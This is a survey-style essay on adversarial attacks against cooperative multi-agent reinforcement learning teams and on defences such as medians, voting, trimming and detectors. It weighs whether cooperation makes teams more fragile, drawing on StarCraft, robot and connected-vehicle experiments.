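Regularisation made little difference to this result. Without it, the attack took away 10.54 points and needed an average total change to the inputs of 9.0, rather than 8.3. The explanation in terms of $d$ is probably incomplete too. When Lin and colleagues fixed the step size at 0.1, the team won 81% of its games against the regularised attacker, but only 2% against one that always aimed for the action the victim valued least. According to that explanation, this action should have been the hardest to induce, because it has the largest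 possible gap.

Replays show the Stalker leaving its team at the start and hiding until the others were nearly dead. It then walked towards the enemy and was usually killed. It sometimes lured teammates along. The other four units mostly had to fight five enemies, and they might well have lost even if they didn't specially depend on the Stalker. Lin and colleagues didn't attack a team of independently trained agents, so their experiment shows that one cooperative team was fragile but doesn't show that cooperation caused the fragility.

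A later result suggests that an attack may not need to be designed for cooperative teams to harm them. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its general method on the same map, again attacking one Stalker in a QMIX team. The method lowered the team's reward further than an earlier attack built for cooperative teams.

### A claim about cooperative AI as a whole

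Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, went much further than Lin and colleagues. They claimed that, like computer vision, "cooperative AI as a whole is vulnerable to adversarial attacks". They argued that methods that help agents cooperate also give an attacker new things to interfere with, and described three examples.

The first is a public belief, which is a probability distribution over what agents privately know, worked out from what everyone can see. Suppose a player who holds item 3 always announces the number 7. On hearing 7, everyone can conclude that the player holds item 3. In general, if $f$ is an agent's private information and $u$ its action, Bayes' rule gives

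$$P(f \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(u)}$$

where every probability also depends on the earlier public information, and $P(u \mid f)$ comes from the agent's known policy. Such beliefs help a group learn to coordinate quickly. But an attacker who can alter the stored probabilities can mislead the group even if its sensors are secure.

Attackers can also target the average used in mean-field methods, which make large groups manageable by giving each agent its own observation and the mean of everyone's. If an attacker shifts the observations of $n$ out of $N$ agents by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction, the mean moves by $n\varepsilon/N$, so one victim in a hundred moves it by $\varepsilon/100$. Fujimoto and Pedersen warn that many small changes can add up, but even shifting every agent's observation this way moves the mean by only $\varepsilon$. The main risk is that the shifted mean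 reaches every agent, including those the attacker never touched.

Their remaining example concerns social dilemmas, where each player may be tempted to exploit the others. Let $R$ be a player's reward when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $S$ when only that player cooperates, and $T$ when only that player defects. A social dilemma requires

$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

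The condition $T > R$ represents greed and $P > S$ represents fear. Fujimoto and Pedersen propose training an attacker to disturb a player's policy network so that the player defects more often.

This example fits cooperative MARL only partly. If two agents share one reward, they earn the same when one cooperates and the other defects, so $S = T$. Since $R > S$, the greed condition $T > R$ cannot hold. The fear condition still can, so an agent may defect because it expects its partner to, and an attacker could encourage that expectation.

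Fujimoto and Pedersen tested only the attack on beliefs, in the two-player game Trade Comm. Each player privately receives one of 12 items. The players take turns announcing one of 12 signals, then each secretly requests one of the 144 possible trades. Both earn 1 if their requests match each other and the items they hold, and 0 otherwise.

The pair learned with Cooperative Approximate Policy Iteration. During training, the attacker used the fast gradient sign method to perturb the pair's beliefs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, by 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Each condition had five training runs. Without an attack, nearly all the runs reached the best possible policy after about 1,000 episodes. The attacked pairs reached it significantly less often, and the two larger perturbations reduced the average reward clearly more than the smallest did.

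These are very large perturbations. A change of 0.5 can turn both certainty (1) and impossibility (0) into 0.5, so the belief no longer distinguishes them. Random noise of that size might also have disrupted learning, but the experiment didn't test it. The attack also took place during training, whereas the best-known results in computer vision concern classifiers that have already been trained.

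The manuscript is marked as a preliminary draft of a working paper. Its single two-player experiment can show that attacks on beliefs are possible, but it can't support a claim about cooperative AI as a whole, particularly since the other two attacks were only proposed. Supporting the comparison with computer vision would require successful attacks across many algorithms and tasks, which researchers already had for image classifiers.

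### Attacks on observations, rewards and actions

A year later, *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added some of that variety. Its test suite, MARLSafe, attacks a team in three ways, on the view that a team is secure only if it withstands all of them.

The observation test used the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 0.05 per input. The reward test reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training episode. For the action test, Guo and colleagues replaced one agent with a "traitor" trained to make the team lose while its teammates' policies stayed fixed. They ran all three tests against QMIX and MAPPO on two maps, 2s3z and one with 11 Marines on each side. The table gives win rates over 32 games.

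| Map | Algorithm | No attack | Observations | Rewards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.88% | 9.38% | 0% | 0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 65.62% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 Marines | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 11 Marines | MAPPO | 100% | 31.25% | 0% | 0% |

The observation test pushed win rates below 15% only for QMIX, although the paper's text doesn't limit the claim to that algorithm. MAPPO still won about two thirds of its games on 2s3z. Both algorithms use the same network design for the agents, so Guo and colleagues suspect that centralised training accounts for the difference. If they are right, a team's robustness can depend as much on how it learns to cooperate as on whether it cooperates.

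In the reward test, the teams learned to run away instead of fighting, because most of the large rewards come from damaging or killing enemies and the test reversed them. On the Marine map, the QMIX team lost only about two of its 11 units on average and killed no enemies. This is a severe failure, but a single agent could learn the same behaviour from reversed rewards. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work on network defence in which reversing 5% of rewards was enough to ruin training.

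The action test is better evidence for the hypothesis. On the original version of the Marine map, ten trained Marines beat 11 enemies almost every time. When Guo and colleagues added an eleventh Marine and made it a traitor, the QMIX team won two of its 32 games and the MAPPO team won none. Ten Marines can win without an eleventh, so the loss of one unit's firepower cannot explain the result.

There are two likely explanations. The traitor hid behind the team while the others fought, and Guo and colleagues believe that this behaviour misled its teammates. Alternatively, the ten loyal Marines had learned to fight only as a team of eleven. Either explanation would support the idea that teams depend too much on their members. Training eleven Marines together and then removing one would help to distinguish between the explanations, but MARLSafe doesn't include that test.

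### Choosing which agents to attack

Lin and colleagues attacked the same Stalker throughout, reasonably assuming that an intruder may gain access to one device but not all. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, argued that this misses the chance to look for the team's weakest member, an option that doesn't exist with a lone agent.

Their attack, c-MBA, starts by learning a model $f$ of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. The attacker also picks a failure state $s_{\text{fail}}$, such as a running robot with zero forward speed. At each step it looks for changes $\Delta_i$ to the victims' observations that solve

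$$\min_{\Delta} \; d\big(f(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),\, s_{\text{fail}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_{i,t} = \pi_i(o_{i,t} + \Delta_i), \;\; \|\Delta_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\Delta_i = 0$ for every agent that isn't a victim. In other words, the attacker predicts how the deceived agents will act and where that will leave the robot, then adjusts the deception to bring it closer to failure. If the attacker doesn't know what failure looks like, it can use the state that followed the lowest reward in its recorded data.

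Pham and colleagues tested c-MBA mainly on simulated robots trained with MADDPG in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, including the four-legged Ant, which has one agent for each leg. With one victim and a budget of 0.05, c-MBA reduced the reward 66% more than an adapted version of Lin and colleagues' attack, and about six to nine times as much as random noise. The adapted version altered the observations with a simpler method than the one that had worked best in StarCraft, so the 66% may overstate c-MBA's advantage. The model of the environment can be crude, since one trained briefly on 200,000 steps worked about as well as one trained for much longer on a million.

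To choose $k$ victims without trying every possible set, Pham and colleagues trained a small network that gives each agent a weight based on the current state. They adjusted the weights and the false observations together, then attacked the $k$ agents with the highest weights. On six-agent HalfCheetah, this reduced the reward by 33% more than attacking the best fixed victims and by 80% more than attacking random ones. It also did 35% more damage than a greedy search, which tried every set at each step and chose the one that seemed best for the next moment.

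An ideal attacker does at least as well when it can choose its victims, because it can always choose the ones it would otherwise have been given. The experiment shows that this choice helps the attacker considerably in practice. However, the learned selection method uses every agent's observation and may switch victims at each step. The attacker therefore needs access to the whole team, even though it alters only a few observations at a time. This is a much stronger assumption than that the attacker has captured one device.

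An attacker can also choose what to target when a single controller runs the whole robot. It can pick which sensor readings to falsify, and may be able to falsify all of them. In a team, the attacker can choose which agents to target, but each agent controls only part of the body. Whether the attacker has an advantage against a team depends on how many agents it can reach.

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied victim selection to StarCraft. At each step, their attack searches for the victims and actions that would most reduce an estimate of the team's future reward. They trained this estimate on games that included bad actions, which avoids the problem with $Q_{tot}$ that Lin and colleagues had noticed. With a budget of 0.1 per input, QMIX won 52% of its games on 2s3z with one victim and 10% with two. The 52% is far above the 0% that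 Lin and colleagues reported on the same map, probably in large part because their attack could use larger steps when small ones failed.

Zhou and Liu's other maps suggest that the makeup of the team matters. The teams on 8m and 3s5z both have eight units, but 8m has only Marines, while 3s5z has three Stalkers and five Zealots. When one unit was attacked, QMIX won 84% of its games on 8m but only 32% on 3s5z. Without a harmful attack, it won at least 90% on both. Eight identical Marines can presumably replace one another more easily than units with different roles. On 8m, one of the rival attacks did more damage than Zhou and Liu's even though it picked its victim at random. The maps also differ in difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive.

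Choosing which agents to attack is hard in large groups, since there are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 agents from 1,000. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that finding the worst set is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Their approximate method beat the alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks, in tests on groups of 50 to 400 agents.

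The benefit to the attacker of choosing which agents to control varied a lot. In a simulated battle where the attacker controlled 18 of 144 agents, random selection left the team with a reward of 731 and the best selection left it with 505. With 8 of 64 agents, the rewards were 298 and 282, a difference well within the variation between runs. Li and colleagues also found that some agents mattered much more than others, particularly those in positions where they met the enemy often. This is a problem for defenders too, because they can't easily confirm that testing has found the weakest members of a large team.

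### Attacks on the cooperation itself

Some newer attacks target coordination between agents more directly. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) describes attacks that alter observations so that agents perceive their shared surroundings inconsistently. It reports success in 22 environments, even for attackers with no access to the agents' networks. This weakness does seem particular to teams, since a single agent has no teammates whose perceptions could conflict with its own. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits helpfulness by targeting one agent and then the teammates that respond.

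Safety rules may also make teams more fragile. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams that have to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. They suggest that agents which rely on each other to stay within shared limits become more predictable, and so easier to attack. But all four algorithms they attacked enforce such limits, so the experiments don't compare these teams with ones that have no safety rules.

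Their attacker alters the observations of a few agents to raise the safety cost, and plans for the healthy agents' efforts to compensate. Zhu and colleagues proved a limit on how far an attack at one step can raise the expected future cost $V_c$:

$$\tilde{V}_c(s) - V_c(s) \le 2 m^2 \varepsilon L c \left( p(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of victims, $L$ measures how sharply a policy can react to a change in its input, $c$ is the most that one agent can contribute to the cost, and $p(s)$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step. Doubling the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ doubles the limit, while doubling the number of victims quadruples it. If the actual damage grew as fast as the limit, this would be strong support for the idea that failures in a team compound each other.

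In the experiments, the harm grew more slowly. On a simulated robot hand divided among six agents, a team trained with the algorithm WCMASAC had a safety cost of 7.2 without an attack. The version of the attack that targets cost directly raised this to 13.2 with one victim, 18.8 with two and 26.3 with three. These increases of 6.0, 11.6 and 19.1 are roughly proportional to the number of victims. For another algorithm, MACPO, the increases were 40.4, 60.3 and 63.7, so the third victim added very little. The attacks did not lower either team's average reward, so an operator who watched only the reward would not have noticed them.

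## The case that numbers protect a team

In most of those experiments, a deceived agent had no way to check its observations against a teammate's. When agents share what they see, a team can have several reports of the same thing, and an attacker may be able to falsify only some of them. A team may also have spare agents that can do the work of one that fails.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking control of any given agent, independently of the others. In a team of five, it controls at least one member 41% of the time but a majority only 0.9% of the time. A team that can safely follow its majority is therefore less than a tenth as likely to be compromised as a single agent, but a team that any one member can ruin is about four times as likely. These figures assume independence, but agents that run copies of the same network share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one will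 probably work on the rest.

### Diluting one false message

The main evidence comes from *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which studies vehicles that help each other detect objects. Each vehicle runs its laser scan through the first part of a neural network and sends the result, a grid of numbers called a feature map, to the others. The receiving vehicle combines the maps and runs the rest of the network, which draws boxes around the objects it finds. The attacker controls one sender, has white-box access, and can change each number in its own feature map by up to 0.1. It tries to make the receiver miss real objects and report false ones.

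This is shared perception rather than a learned team policy, because the network learns from labelled scenes, chooses no actions and earns no team reward. The results therefore concern how agents combine messages and don't directly measure how well a team acts on them.

The scans came from real drives, with simulated views for the other vehicles in each scene. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when detections are missed or false. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps closely with the true one. One vehicle in each attacked group is the attacker.

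| How the receiver combines maps | 2 vehicles, clean | 4, clean | 6, clean | 2, attacked | 4, attacked | 6, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.09 | 89.25 | 92.43 | 0.90 | 12.93 | 41.77 |
| Graph network with averages | 82.19 | 89.93 | 92.94 | 7.55 | 52.31 | 76.18 |
| Graph network with medians | 82.11 | 87.12 | 90.75 | 12.8 | 67.70 | 86.30 |

The standard version is a graph network, in which the vehicles' features repeatedly influence each other. On average, the attack reduced its performance by 75 points with two vehicles, 38 with four and 17 with six. Random noise of the same size had no effect.

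Dilution explains at least part of this pattern. Averaging is a partial defence, although Fujimoto and Pedersen treated averages as a target for attackers. When one of $N$ vehicles changes its map by $\delta$, a plain average moves by only $\delta/N$. Under the limit of 0.1, the average can move by 0.05 with two vehicles and by about 0.017 with six.

However, a smaller shift does not necessarily do proportionally less damage. With plain averaging and six vehicles, the attack still removed 51 of 92 points. Small changes to the many numbers in a feature map can add up, as they do for the pixels of an image.

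Tu and colleagues also tested a simulated fleet of drones that photograph objects on a table from different angles and average their features. Under attack, the drones scored 0.4 with two agents, 4.5 with four and only 13.8 with six. The attack used 15 gradient steps on each drone scene. Against the vehicles, it used one step per frame and carried its changes over from the previous frame. A weaker attack may therefore explain some of the protection seen in the vehicle experiment.

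### Averages and medians

Dilution offers no protection if the attacker can send any value. To move the average of $N$ messages by $\delta$, the attacker adds $N\delta$ to its own. Suppose four vehicles estimate the distance to an obstacle as 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 metres, and a fifth reports 1,000. The average is 208 metres, but the median is 10.1.

As long as the attackers are a minority, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest values, however extreme the false values are. The attackers can still shift it within that range. With two agents there is no majority, and medians barely helped the pairs of vehicles in the table.

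With larger groups, medians raised the score under attack by 15 points for four vehicles and 10 for six. They also lowered the score on clean data by 2.8 and 2.2 points, because a median discards information. A softened version of the median lowered the clean score by less than half a point in both cases and still scored 84.99 under attack with six vehicles.

### Why recovery was easier

Adversarial training prevented nearly all of the damage from attacks in the vehicle experiment. With four vehicles, one attacker reduced the undefended network's score from 89.93 to 52.31. After training against such attacks, the network scored 90.09 on clean data and 90.00 under attack. Defended image classifiers usually lose some clean accuracy and remain much easier to fool than this network.

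Tu and colleagues concluded that recovery was easier than in traditional single-agent attacks. A likely reason is that an attacker can alter all of an image, but here the receiver's own features and those of the honest vehicles remain intact. However, they compared their results with earlier work on other tasks, and didn't attack a single vehicle's perception under the same conditions. A one-step attack is also a lenient test of a defence, even when it builds on changes from earlier frames.

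The score of the network trained against one attacker fell to 75.28 when three of the four vehicles attacked together. A network trained against three attackers scored 88.51 under the same attack, higher than two honest vehicles scored without any attack. It must still have been getting useful information from the altered maps, presumably because the attackers could change them only slightly.

An attack is also harder without access to the receiver's network. Two networks trained for the same task can represent a scene with quite different internal numbers, so a change designed for one may have no effect on the other. With two vehicles, an ordinary transfer attack, designed on a substitute network, lowered the score only from 82.19 to 81.31. When the attackers first intercepted real messages and trained the substitute to produce similar ones, the score fell to 72.45. The attack with full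 access reduced it to 7.55.

### A guarantee against whole false messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, applied majority voting to agents that choose actions. Their defence assumes a limit on how many messages an attacker can alter at each step, but not on how much the attacker can change each message.

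During training, each agent acts on its own observations and $k$ randomly chosen messages. After training, the agent works out which action it would take for every possible set of $k$ messages. It then takes the most common action or, if actions are continuous, the median of each component.

Suppose there are $N$ agents, so that each receives $N-1$ messages, of which $C$ are false. With discrete actions, the guarantee holds whenever the number of votes for the winning action, $u_{\max}$, satisfies

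$$u_{\max} > \binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

The right-hand side counts the subsets that contain at least one false message. With ten agents and two false messages, there are 36 subsets of size two, of which 21 are entirely honest and 15 contain a false message. An action with 16 or more votes must therefore have the support of at least one honest pair. When this holds at every step, the agent's total reward cannot fall below the worst it could get from honest subsets without an attack. That minimum may be low if some honest pairs leave out important information.

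For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must be honest:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The condition holds with two false messages out of nine, since 21 is more than 18. With three, it fails even though the attackers are still a minority, because only 15 pairs remain honest. Single messages ($k=1$) would satisfy the condition against any minority, but an agent that acts on one message at a time learns less from its teammates, so the choice of $k$ trades ordinary performance against robustness.

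For continuous actions, the guarantee is that each component of the action stays within the range given by honest subsets. If some of these subsets give a speed of 40 miles per hour and others 50, as in an example from Sun and colleagues, 45 is probably safe too. But if some give a path to the left of an obstacle and others a path to the right, the median may be to drive straight into it. Sun and colleagues' bound on the lost reward therefore depends on how much the results of actions within the range can differ.

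They tested the defence with nine agents that gather food and with ten distributors that restock products. In both tasks, an attacker learned which false messages would most reduce one victim's reward. With one or two false messages, the defended victim earned about as much reward as it did without an attack. With three, it still did better than undefended agents and adversarially trained agents. Both of those sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

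Adversarial training worked well for the vehicles but failed here, probably because this attacker could replace a message entirely. Ignoring some messages helped even without a vote. In the food task, an agent that used a single random pair of messages at each step still did much better than an agent with no defence. If two of an agent's eight messages are false, a random pair contains no false message 54% of the time, whereas an agent that uses all eight always includes the false ones.

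### Finding the malicious vehicle

Voting limits the damage without identifying the attacker. A receiver that could identify and exclude the attacker could go back to using all the remaining messages. Most work on identifying attackers since 2025 concerns connected vehicles. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes several such defences, including the earlier ROBOSAC, which combines the features of randomly chosen vehicles and checks whether the result agrees with what the receiver sees on its own.

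A detector can also compare features directly, so it doesn't have to produce a full set of boxes for every check. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts each sender's feature map from the receiver's own and trains a classifier to recognise malicious differences. With changes of up to 0.25, it caught 97.4% of malicious senders on average and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of honest ones. One attacker reduced average precision from 79.9 to 25.2, measured with a looser overlap requirement than in the earlier table. CP-Guard+ raised it to 71.9, while ROBOSAC raised it to 62.2.

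Smaller changes were harder to detect. At the limit of 0.1, the classifier still caught 99% of PGD attacks but only 57% of those made with the fast gradient sign method. The detection rate for the latter fell to 29% when the training data included no attacks of that type. Missing a weak attack may do little harm, but Hu and colleagues didn't test attackers who design their changes to evade the detector, and such attackers have defeated many image defences.

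Comparing messages with the receiver's own view also assumes that the receiver's sensors are sound. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the previous trusted frame for comparison instead. The similarity between boxes found in consecutive frames is normally about 0.8, but it rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack. At each frame, the method splits the vehicles into two groups, checks each group's result against the previous frame, and gives credit to the members of any group that passes.

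If the groups were random, each of $k$ attackers would have an even chance of being in the other group, so a group would contain no attackers with probability about $2^{-k}$. A pass rate of one quarter thus suggests two attackers, and the vehicles that never receive credit are the suspects. With five vehicles, the method identified every attacker even when four were malicious, which a majority vote could not do. However, it needs a clean first frame and a sudden change for the comparison to detect.

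An attacker may instead hide a single object and report everything else correctly. If one of 20 objects disappears, the similarity between frames is still 19/20, or 0.95, well above the level for honest frames. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, point out that trust scores that combine a vehicle's reports on all objects have the same problem. A vehicle that misreports one object in 20 looks 95% reliable, and watching it for longer doesn't help if the proportion stays the same.

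Their method keeps a separate trust score for each pair of vehicle and object when a disagreement persists, and the lowest of these limits the trust in the vehicle. The evidence comes from the other vehicles, with a weight of

$$w = \lambda\,|2q - 1|$$

where $q$ is their estimate of the probability that the object exists and $\lambda$ is a constant. If they are certain either way, $w$ equals $\lambda$. If they have no idea, $q$ is 0.5 and the weight is zero, so the method cannot check a report about something that nobody else can see. In tests with invented objects, it detected up to 96 percentage points more attackers than ROBOSAC, with fewer false alarms. Liu and colleagues assume only one compromised vehicle, so these results don't show what happens when several support the same false report.

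### Attackers that coordinate or adapt

Attackers do more damage when they plan together. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, two attackers among six vehicles reduced the score to 64.0 when each worked alone and to 54.5 when they chose their changes jointly. With three attackers, the scores were 51.6 and 35.1.

Larger teams still seemed more robust when the proportion of attackers stayed the same. With half of the vehicles attacking jointly, the score was 7.6 for two vehicles, 28.3 for four and 35.1 for six, though even 35.1 is a poor score. Taking a median or majority vote cannot guarantee a correct result once half the reports are false.

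A learned defence can also fail when the attacker learns to get around it. Xue and colleagues tested this on a team of three predators, in which at least two had to act together to catch their prey. One predator sent harmful messages but otherwise behaved normally. Its messages reduced the team's return by 40% in one version of the task and 33% in another.

They then trained a filter to detect malicious messages and reconstruct the originals. It restored most of the lost performance. But when they kept the filter fixed and retrained the attacker against it, the return fell again, by about 30% and 20%.

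The method treats attack and defence as a game. It keeps a collection of attackers and a collection of filters, plays them against each other, and finds the mixture of filters with the best worst-case result. It then trains a new attacker against that mixture and a new filter against the best mixture of attackers, adds both to the collections, and repeats. If neither side can improve, the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, and no attacker can do more damage to the team than the current mixture of attackers does.

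In practice, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best replies, so a better attacker may still exist. The gains were also modest. Compared with a single trained filter, the expected return rose from 40.7 to 41.8 in the first predator task and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the second. On two StarCraft maps, it rose by 8% and 9%. The vote by Sun and colleagues has the advantage that its guarantee holds however the attacker chooses its messages. But it requires a larger team, because a predator with two teammates has no honest majority among its messages if one of them is false.

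### One stubborn agent during learning

Dilution is much less useful when agents repeatedly average the same information. Some teams learn without a central trainer. Each agent has a private reward, and the agents try to maximise the average of all their rewards. To estimate this average, each agent updates its parameters from its own reward and then averages them with its neighbours' parameters, a procedure called consensus.

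Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that sends its parameters to the others but ignores theirs. To see the effect, suppose that all the honest agents start with the value 0, that the stubborn agent always reports 1, and that everyone else takes a plain average at each round. After $t$ rounds, the honest agents hold the value

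$$x_t = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^t$$

With five agents, this is 0.2 after one round and 0.89 after ten. With 50 agents, it is 0.02 after one round but still reaches 0.89 after about 110 rounds. Adding agents slows the attacker down but doesn't change the final outcome for the team.

In the full algorithm, the honest agents also keep learning from their own rewards, which pulls them away from the attacker's value. But these learning steps shrink over time, while the averaging continues at full strength. Figura and colleagues proved that the whole network ends up pursuing the attacker's objective. In their simulation, five agents on a six-by-six grid each had a target cell. Without an attack, all five reached their targets. When one agent was stubborn, only that agent reached its target.

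The remedy in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) is again for each agent to discard the $H$ largest and $H$ smallest values from its neighbours before averaging. If agents trimmed every parameter separately, an attacker could still shift each one a little within the honest range, and those errors can compound. Each agent therefore uses a neighbour's parameters to estimate that neighbour's current prediction error, a single number, and trims these estimates instead.

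They proved that the honest agents' estimates stay bounded if each has at most $H$ malicious neighbours and the network is $(2H+1)$-robust, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group includes an agent with $2H+1$ or more neighbours outside its group. With one attacker, that agent needs three outside neighbours. A fully connected team must have at least five members to meet this condition, because four agents can be split into two pairs, leaving each agent with only two outside neighbours.

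If the malicious agents' behaviour also settles eventually, the honest agents' policies end up near a local optimum, but only for an environment where the malicious agents keep acting as they do. Trimming stops malicious agents from corrupting what the others learn, but it doesn't stop them from interfering in other ways, such as blocking a doorway.

### Teams with and without redundancy

Several reports of the same fact can protect a team if most of them are honest and the receiver limits the influence of each one. A plain average limits that influence only when the size of false values is already limited. Medians, votes and trimming limit it even when false values can be any size, but they usually need at least five agents.

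These defences are weakest where sharing information is most useful. A driver needs another vehicle's report mainly when an object is out of sight. If only one vehicle can see a pedestrian behind a bus, taking the median treats its true report as an outlier, just as it would a false one. In the trading game that Fujimoto and Pedersen used, only the player holding an item knows what it is, so the player's partner cannot check an announcement about it.

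Spare members are a separate kind of redundancy, and many tasks have none. When each agent controls one leg of a simulated robot, no other agent can move that leg. The matching game that gives a reward of 8 when both agents choose B has no spare player either. StarCraft teams of identical units, such as the eight Marines that Zhou and Liu attacked, come closer to having spare members.

Even so, having spare members did not save the ten Marines when Guo and colleagues added a traitor to their team. Comparing observations would probably not have saved them either, because the loyal Marines that saw the traitor hiding behind the team were observing its position accurately.

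## The case that published comparisons do not isolate cooperation

Neither the attacks on StarCraft teams nor the experiments in which vehicles shared what they saw included a single agent for comparison. A third position starts from this gap. Nobody has set it out in full, but several researchers have published parts of it as criticisms of earlier work. On this view, the experiments show that trained teams are brittle, which few people dispute, but not that cooperation makes teams easier to attack. A team could do just as badly for other reasons, because its members run neural networks, which are easy to fool in any setting, and a team that loses a member also loses that member's work.

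### What one random unit does to a team

Some of the best evidence for this position comes from Lin and colleagues, who had proposed that cooperation increases vulnerability. They deceived the Stalker in their QMIX team with false observations, and they also controlled it directly, comparing several ways of choosing its actions. They ran each of these attacks for 500 games. The last column gives the reward lost as a share of the largest loss, 10.65 points.

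| What controlled the Stalker | Team reward | Win rate | Share of the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% | – |
| Random choice | 11.10 | 3.40% | 84% |
| The action with the lowest $Q_{tot}$ | 10.58 | 1.41% | 88% |
| The action the Stalker valued least | 10.52 | 1.00% | 89% |
| A policy trained to lower the team reward | 9.39 | 0% | over 99% |
| The same, with a penalty for actions that are hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% | 100% |

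When one unit acted at random, the team lost 8.90 points and nearly all of its wins. An attacker who knew nothing about the team would have done about 84% of the trained attacker's damage by scrambling one unit's commands. The trained attacker lowered the score by another 1.75 points.

Some of the attacks through false observations did less harm than random action. The best attack based on the fast gradient sign method left the team with a reward of 11.63 and a win rate of 7.33%. It also changed the inputs by a total of 20.4 on average, more than twice as much as Lin and colleagues' main attack.

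On an evenly matched map like 2s3z, the disadvantage of having one useless member tends to grow during a battle, because the larger side kills faster and therefore loses fewer units. A team that loses the battle also misses the bonus for winning, whatever caused the loss. This leaves a clever attacker little room to do more damage. With the win rate already down to 3.4%, even a perfect attack could lower it by only another 3.4 percentage points. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the team was robust and that the attack only looked impressive.

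The random-teammate control measures how much of the damage depends on the attacker's skill. It does not show whether a team is more fragile than a single agent, because a lone agent that acts at random also fails, and it has no teammates to compensate for its errors.

To test the hypothesis about cooperation, one would have to divide the damage differently. Let $J_5$ be the reward of the trained team of five and $J_{\text{att}}$ its reward under attack. Let $J_4$ be the reward of a team that trained with only four members, and $J_{5-1}$ the reward of the trained five after one of them is taken away. Then

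$$J_5 - J_{\text{att}} = \underbrace{(J_5 - J_4)}_{\text{worth of a fifth unit}} + \underbrace{(J_4 - J_{5-1})}_{\text{dependence on the fifth unit}} + \underbrace{(J_{5-1} - J_{\text{att}})}_{\text{active harm}}$$

Any team that loses a unit loses that unit's worth, even if its members barely cooperate. Lin and colleagues suspected dependence, meaning that the other four units have learned to rely on the fifth and do worse without it than four units need to. Active harm is any damage the attacker does beyond removing a unit, such as luring teammates away. Lin and colleagues measured only the total loss of 10.65 points, which could be mostly the unit's worth or mostly dependence, with quite different implications.

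The traitor experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to separating these explanations. The eleventh Marine contributed almost nothing to the team, so dependence and active harm are the remaining explanations for the defeat.

### Losing an ally or falling under an attacker's influence

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, raised the same objection to a later attack, in which a compromised team member tries to sway the others. They argued that the work on this attack had not established whether the team failed because the attacker influenced its teammates or simply because the team lost an ally it needed. They also reported that making one team member act at random could severely increase the failure rate in their own experiments. They give no figure, so this only weakly supports what Lin and colleagues'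 table shows.

Peng and colleagues avoid the problem in their own attack by leaving the team intact. The attacker controls bystanders, which belong to neither side and may not take part in the victims' task, but can still affect the victims by where they go. The researchers trained the bystanders with QMIX and rewarded them when the victims failed. Because each bystander sees only part of the battle, they also trained a second network to estimate this reward at each step from what the bystanders could observe.

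The method works on both single agents and teams, so its results are more relevant here than most. The table lists success rates in StarCraft battles and two simulated driving tasks.

| Task | Victims | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1m | One Marine | 100% | 4% |
| 1c_vs_30zg | One Colossus | 100% | 10% |
| Intersection | One car | 72% | 28% |
| 8m | Eight Marines | 95% | 8% |
| MMM | Ten units of three types | 96% | 0% |
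| Highway | Three cars | 100% | 12% |

In StarCraft, the losses were similar: the lone victims lost 96 and 90 percentage points, and the teams lost 87 and 96. We might expect a visible difference if cooperation made agents much easier to attack, or if having more agents protected them.

The tasks have little in common. A duel between two Marines is a different problem from a battle between two groups of eight, and the single car faced as many hostile bystanders as the group of three. Peng and colleagues found that their attackers learned faster on harder maps, and concluded that agents with harder tasks are more vulnerable. Teams might therefore look fragile because researchers tend to give them hard tasks. The bystanders may also have done some of their damage by getting in the way, which would hamper a lone agent just as much. However, the victims in StarCraft had trained among bystanders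 that moved at random, so they were used to having bystanders present.

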